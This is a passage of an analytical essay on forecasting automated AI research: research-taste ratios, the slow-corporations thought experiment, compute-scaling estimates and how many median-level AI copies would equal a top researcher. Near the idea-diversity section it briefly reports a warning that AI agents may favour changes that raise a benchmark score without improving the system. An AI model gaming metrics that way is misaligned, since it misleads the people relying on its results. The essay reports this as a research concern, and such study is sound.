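| Average over everyone, as in the AI Futures Model | Falls by a factor of 1.09 | Rises by a factor of 3.4 |
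| Halfway between median and best on a log scale, as in AI 2027 | Falls by a factor of 1.9 | Rises by a factor of 1.9 |
| The best researchers choose for everyone | Falls by a factor of 3.7 | No change |

If the best researchers already choose every project, AI that merely matches them does not improve research taste, though its speed and the number of copies still help. AI better than any human brings the same gain under all three rules, because by then it has replaced everyone.

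The table also bears on a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three companies with the same total computing power:

- NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year.
- SlowCorp has 800 people, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and they have only a week.
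- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 people, all world-class, and they have 50 years.

Greenblatt expects that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp is 50 times faster than NormalCorp, the same ratio as between NormalCorp and SlowCorp, and its workforce is larger by an even greater factor than NormalCorp's is over SlowCorp's. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects automation to help only a little would need to explain why speeding researchers up matters so much less than slowing them down.

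One possible explanation is that today's companies are near a point where extra labour stops helping, but Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we shouldn't assume this without specific evidence. They imagine aliens who think at one-fiftieth of human speed and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could believe that their own companies were near this limit, but they would be wrong, because a company like ours would greatly outperform theirs. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that, unless there is specific evidence that humans are at the limit, we should expect a similar gain from the next step.

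The comparison treats a loss of quality and a gain in quality as roughly equal, which is true only in the middle row of the table. If the best few people set the direction, losing them does SlowCorp great harm, while having thousands more of them helps AutomatedCorp little. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this and say that a more symmetrical version would lower or raise everyone by the full median-to-best gap. That would make AutomatedCorp's best people superhuman, and they wanted to keep the example within the human range.

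### What ten times the effective compute buys

Greenblatt has also estimated how quickly AI would improve beyond the best humans. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession and gives three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast. He describes the 1.2 figure as a guess of a bit more than one standard deviation, with huge error bars.

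Most of his evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 scored 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on parts of the SAT, GRE and LSAT, and he thinks it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the model before in competitive programming and a mathematics competition, with roughly a tenfold increase in compute each time. Rougher comparisons gave 2 to 6 standard deviations based on human brain size and 2 to 4 based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero. None of these measures research taste, and a standard deviation on an exam that anyone can sit may not equal one among professional researchers.

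Greenblatt guesses that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation of AI research. That is six tenfold steps, or 7.2 standard deviations. He expects AI to start slightly below the best human, so it would finish the year about six standard deviations above. He puts the gap between a leading company's median employee and its best few at about three standard deviations. The AI would therefore be about two of these gaps above the best human, which meets the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher.

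How much better its research would be depends on the top-to-median ratio. With σ = 0.42, a gain of 7.2 standard deviations multiplies taste by about 21. If three standard deviations correspond to the survey's overall ratio of 6.25, the same gain multiplies research productivity by about 80.

Greenblatt also considers a model in which a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's rank in a profession twentyfold, for example from 100th best to 5th. An AI that is already the best would become as good as the best person on 20 Earths. In a field of 2 million people, six tenfold increases starting from 10th place would improve AI by about three standard deviations instead of seven, so its taste would rise about 3.5-fold instead of 21-fold. He thinks the rank model may work better near the top of the human range but predicts improvement that is too slow beyond it. For example, he expects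 the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths. He also warns that returns could diminish sharply just above the human range even if they do not within it.

### Davidson's fourfold assumption

Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could improve its own software, assumed that AI researchers trained with ten times the effective compute make progress four times as fast. He estimates the effect of better researchers by converting the improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Because no number of average people may be able to match a genius, he asks how many average people would add as much as making researchers slightly better. If, for example, making researchers one standard deviation better is worth having three times as many, and this speeds up progress by 1.5 times, he assumes that every further standard deviation also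 speeds it up by 1.5 times.

After six standard deviations, progress is about 11 times as fast, which the model treats as equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers (3⁶). Davidson says it would be extremely unrealistic to expect adding more people to keep speeding up progress at that rate. He hopes this error cancels the other one, since most of the extra "researchers" in his model represent better researchers.

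Davidson later checked the fourfold figure by combining AI 2027's survey with Greenblatt's estimate of standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at first got only about 1.5. A commenter pointed out that he had used AI 2027's 2.5, the ratio between a company of top researchers and a real company, which already has some. He needed 6.25, the ratio between top and median researchers, and using it raised his result to 2.2. A direct calculation gives about the same. If 6.25 corresponds to three standard deviations, then 1.2 standard deviations correspond to 6.25^(1.2/3), or about 2.1.

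The remaining gap between 2.2 and 4 is smaller than it looks, because Greenblatt's tenfold increase also goes towards more copies and more speed. AI would gain more ability if the whole increase went towards ability. Davidson also suggests that returns may increase near the top, because the most intelligent researcher in the world can find ideas that nobody else could have found first. He guesses that the survey's answer might have been similar if it had compared the best researcher with the 10th best instead of the median. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the best to the 10th best would be much smaller than the ratio of the best to the median, about 1.7 instead of 6.25 in a company of 1,000.

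### A forecast without research taste

Kwa's own model does not use a top-to-median ratio. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and treats taste and engineering as one kind of work. Kwa sees the taste needed early on as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores the taste that would matter later. Research output is

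(human labour ÷ share of tasks that AI cannot do)^α × computing power^ζ

Here α and ζ measure the returns to labour and to computing power. When AI can do 99% of tasks, humans concentrate on the remaining 1%, which multiplies effective human labour by 100. This makes research 1.6 to 5 times as fast with the same computing power, given Kwa's range for α of about 0.1 to 0.35. In the AI Futures Model, raising every researcher to the 99.9th percentile of taste makes research 3.4 times as fast. Leaving out taste can therefore omit a speedup as large as the one from automating 99% of tasks.

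The model still predicts 99% automation in about 2032, and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, partly because computing power keeps growing. The date depends most on how quickly software becomes harder to improve and on how much more capable AI must become to automate more tasks. METR presents these as forecasts of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. Kwa acknowledges that progress could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

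### Which forecasts change most with the ratio

The top-to-median ratio has little effect on the AI Futures Model's forecast of when AI will fully automate coding. Kwa found that the forecast date depends mainly on assumptions about the length of coding task that AI can complete. One of them, about whether the growth in task length accelerates, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The ratio matters more after coding is automated. Kwa found that it is one of several factors that could stretch the time from automated coding to superintelligence to more than six and a half years. The most important factor was how many standard deviations of taste AI gains as effective compute grows.

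The table shows results from AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model recalculated with different top-to-median ratios, with everything else left at its median value. It treats a company's best researcher as the 99.9th percentile of its researchers.

| Best ÷ median in research taste | AI 2027: speed-up from a superintelligent AI researcher | AI 2027: months to reach it after AI matches the best human | AI Futures Model: length of each doubling of research speed ÷ the one before |
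|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 3.25 | 260 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.7 | 340 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 6.25 | 980 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

In AI 2027, raising the ratio from 2 to 10 makes the final speed-up 25 times as large but shortens the wait only from about five months to two. Most of the wait comes at the start, when research still runs at about 25 times human speed regardless of the ratio.

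In the AI Futures Model, successive doublings get shorter if the top-to-median ratio is above about 5.3 and longer if it is below. The model's own ratio of 3.7 is below this threshold, while the survey's 6.25 for taste and engineering together is above it. The threshold was much lower in AI 2027, where research accelerates if the best researcher is more than 1.5 times as good as the median, because effort grows 1.5-fold between AI that matches the median researcher and AI that matches the best.

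Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of about two weeks to 56 years for the time between AI that matches the best researcher and a superintelligent AI researcher. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much work is needed, which they put at 2.3 to 380 years of human research. Their simulation left out uncertainty about the progress multipliers, so the interval does not reflect uncertainty about the top-to-median ratio.

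## How many median-level AI researchers would equal one top human?

The earlier replacement numbers rest on the assumption that ordinary researchers are different people with different ideas and weaknesses. Median-level AI researchers would probably be copies of one model, so they could all miss the same thing.

### Median of which group?

In AI 2027, the best researcher at a leading laboratory has 3.25 times the research taste of the median researcher there. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's lower guess, the same researcher has nearly ten times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

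An AI system that matched only the worldwide median would therefore need many more copies to equal a top researcher than one that matched the laboratory's median. The number rises from about 3 to 10 if contributions add up, from about 11 to 95 if extra researchers help less and less (λ = 0.5), and from about 5 to 60 if only the best idea counts. These figures, and those below, are for copies that work at human speed with a median researcher's share of computing power.

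### Copies that share blind spots

When only the best idea counts, about seven median researchers match someone 3.7 times as good as they are, if their ideas vary independently with a log spread of 1. The quality of a copy's idea has two parts:

log quality = part common to all copies + part that differs from copy to copy

Suppose the common part accounts for three quarters of the variance. The part that differs then has a variance of 0.25 and a log spread of 0.5, the square root of the variance. With that spread, as in the earlier example, the replacement number rises from about 7 to about 156. This arithmetic is illustrative, because nobody has measured how much of the variance copies share.

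The figure of 156 also assumes that the common part is average. If the common part is one standard deviation better than average because the question suits the model, three or four copies can match the top researcher, but if it is one standard deviation worse, it takes about 100,000. Using several models would reduce this risk. One copy each of seven models with nothing in common would do as well as seven independent people.

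Human colleagues share blind spots too, since they read the same papers. If half the variance were common to everyone in a laboratory, it would take about 21 of them to match the top researcher, so it may be fairer to compare 21 people with 156 copies.

A company may be able to run enough copies of an AI researcher to make up the difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that a leading company could run 200,000 automated researchers in 2027 on 5% of its computing power. If each had one idea and the ideas were independent, the best would usually be as good as a typical idea from someone 90 times as good as the median researcher. If the ideas had three quarters of their variance in common, the best would match a typical idea from someone about nine times as good. In both cases, the company would have to find the best of the 200,000 ideas.

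### AI 2027's penalty for lack of diversity

Kokotajlo and Lifland include a penalty in their forecast for the blind spots that copies of an AI researcher share, since a copy that is stuck cannot ask a colleague who thinks differently. The copies do not lack expertise, because the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the work of top researchers with different specialities.

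For AI that only writes code, they multiply research speed by 0.8 to 1, because human colleagues can still help. For AI that does the whole job, one of their methods uses 0.3 to 1. The method they trust more uses 0.25 to 0.95 in their table but 0.28 to 0.95 in their text. The midpoint on a log scale is about 0.5 either way, so the difference hardly matters. They describe this method's range as a wild guess.

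A penalty of 0.5 halves the speed of research. Making up for it would take eight or nine times as many copies, because in the same forecast 30 times as many workers make research only three times as fast. In the example above, sharing three quarters of the variance raised the number of copies needed about 22-fold, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.37. That is within the forecast's range, though both the example and the range are guesses.

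### The argument about cloning Ava

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author who posts as cdkg, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two people, because each person brings new ideas, training and experience.

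cdkg replied with a thought experiment. Suppose that a laboratory could make any number of copies of Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as human engineers do. If the laboratory hired people instead, it would have to choose from a limited pool, and each new recruit would tend to be worse than the last. cdkg also pointed out that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of repeating one task to improve its accuracy.

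The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava might increase output almost in proportion to their number, but said a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where nobody could correct her biases. The commenter also doubted that five instances of ChatGPT would produce final ideas five times as good as one would.

Both could be right, but about different kinds of work. If Ava's copies each fix a different fault in a large program, their contributions roughly add up. Their shared biases matter much more if they all try to choose the company's next research direction.

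However, cdkg's point about the limited pool depends on Ava being exceptional. It does not help the case for median-level AI, because half of any population is better than its median. Among seven people chosen at random from a laboratory where taste has a log spread of 0.42, the best typically has about 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, while seven copies of the median researcher all have median taste.

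AI workers that share the same parameters might coordinate better than human workers do. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that human companies lose a lot through poor communication and people pursuing their own interests.

### How varied are AI-generated research ideas?

Copies of a model do not all produce the same work, because their output is partly random. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), an AI agent searched for better ways to control transmission power in mobile networks. A colleague's similar search, run with comparable instructions, produced a different design and a lower score. An early difference between runs can change everything the agent tries afterwards.

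Even so, several studies have found that AI ideas resemble one another. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Nineteen chat models that answer without a separate reasoning stage produced a narrow set of ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. No model proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist, whereas human scientists did so more freely.

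Using models from different companies may not add much variety of ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science. They argue that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them towards the consensus. They also argue that adding AI critics would not solve this, because critics only choose among ideas the model has already produced. Their experiment does not establish what causes the convergence.

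Similar ideas can still be good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people and AI by asking customers what they would buy. The AI ideas were less varied but better on average, and were seven times as likely to be among the best 10%. Median-level AI researchers would not have this advantage, because their average idea is by definition no better than the median human researcher's.

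The way agents get feedback also makes them converge. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed 10,000 experiments run by AI agents, some based on Claude and some on Google's Gemini. The two groups explored differently at first, but a shared leaderboard drew them towards the same component. A measure of variety in their experiments fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 after instructions to diversify took effect. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) calls this narrowing "algorithmic mode collapse" and warns that agents may favour changes that reliably raise the score even when they don't improve the system.

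Two studies linked to the AI company Anthropic tested whether more variety improves results, and their findings conflict. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Copies given different starting directions improved faster and reached a higher score than copies given none, which soon concentrated on a few methods such as self-training.

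In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents try to remove faults from small models. To stop models agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and 95% used the same approach against power-seeking. But giving the five agents different human ideas to start from did not improve their results, possibly because these faults already had well-known remedies, so exploring other methods gained little.

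Chen and colleagues also ran agents that accepted only methods an AI judge rated as novel. Novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on the first fault and from 42 to 66 on the second, above the human ideas' 36 and 41. In a broader behaviour test, the novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against agreeing with false beliefs. So instructions can reduce some of the sameness, though more novel methods are not always better.

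### AI agents against human researchers

There is weak evidence that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, is a median-level AI researcher. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared agents' papers with 200 human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Claude Code's 39 papers averaged 5.45 on the study's review score, and the human submissions averaged 5.42. The evidence is weak because the score barely separates good papers from bad ones. Accepted human papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34.

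Agents do best when they can measure success. In Wen and colleagues' study, a score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was not statistically significant.

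Chen and colleagues compared agents with a larger group of people, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the 30 proposals covered seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

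Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not use results to improve their methods, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Assuming independent attempts with a log spread of 0.5, the best of 150 agent methods would typically match the best of four human proposals even if the typical human proposal were 2.2 times as good as the typical agent method. The agents could make so many attempts because each took only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A laboratory could not try 150 ideas that each needed a large training run.

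The result also does not show how many agents would replace a top researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest people in the field, and that researchers at leading laboratories might develop better ideas with more time and resources.

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but researchers who had worked on the original papers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. These reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have influenced them.

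Both agents started with sensible hypotheses and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests. One planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of an acceptable paper. At that rate, both agents would fail about half the time, so two failures are weak evidence about how often agents succeed. The reasons for the failures matter more, because they affect whether more attempts would help. If agents failed independently, two attempts at one question would have about an even chance of producing at least one acceptable paper. But a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated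 nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Running a hundred copies may not help if every copy abandons its best idea after one weak test.

### The replacement number under each rule

The table shows how many median-level AI researchers are needed to match one top human. The ratios of 3.7 and 6.25 come from the AI Futures Model and AI 2027's survey, and 10 is roughly how many times better the research taste of a laboratory's best researcher is than the worldwide median.

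| How contributions combine | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3.7 | Ratio of 6.25 | Ratio of 10 | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 2 | 3.7 | 6.25 | 10 | The work splits into separate tasks, and each copy has enough computing power |
| Extra copies help less (λ = 0.5) | 4 | 14 | 39 | 100 | Copies duplicate some of one another's work, and a top researcher's advantage is in quality, not speed |
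| Only the best idea counts, and ideas are independent (s = 1) | 2.5 | 7 | 20 | 65 | Copies' ideas vary as much as those of unrelated people, and the laboratory can identify the best one |
| Only the best idea counts, and copies share three quarters of the variance (s = 0.5) | 8 | 156 | 5,600 | 340,000 | Copies share most of their blind spots, the question suits the model about as well as usual, and the laboratory can identify the best idea |
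| Every step must succeed, with one attempt | No number | No number | No number | No number | One mistake ruins the project, and nobody can catch it and try again |

Copies that share a fixed amount of computing power would be worth less than the first row implies. Forethought's interviewees expected 900 times as much labour (30 copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast) to make AI progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time and computing power. If progress grows as a power of labour, and a researcher 3.7 times as good makes it 3.7 times as fast, a 20-fold speedup implies a replacement number of about 20, and a 2-fold speedup implies about 380,000. These copies would be more varied than copies of a single model, because they are copies of many different people.
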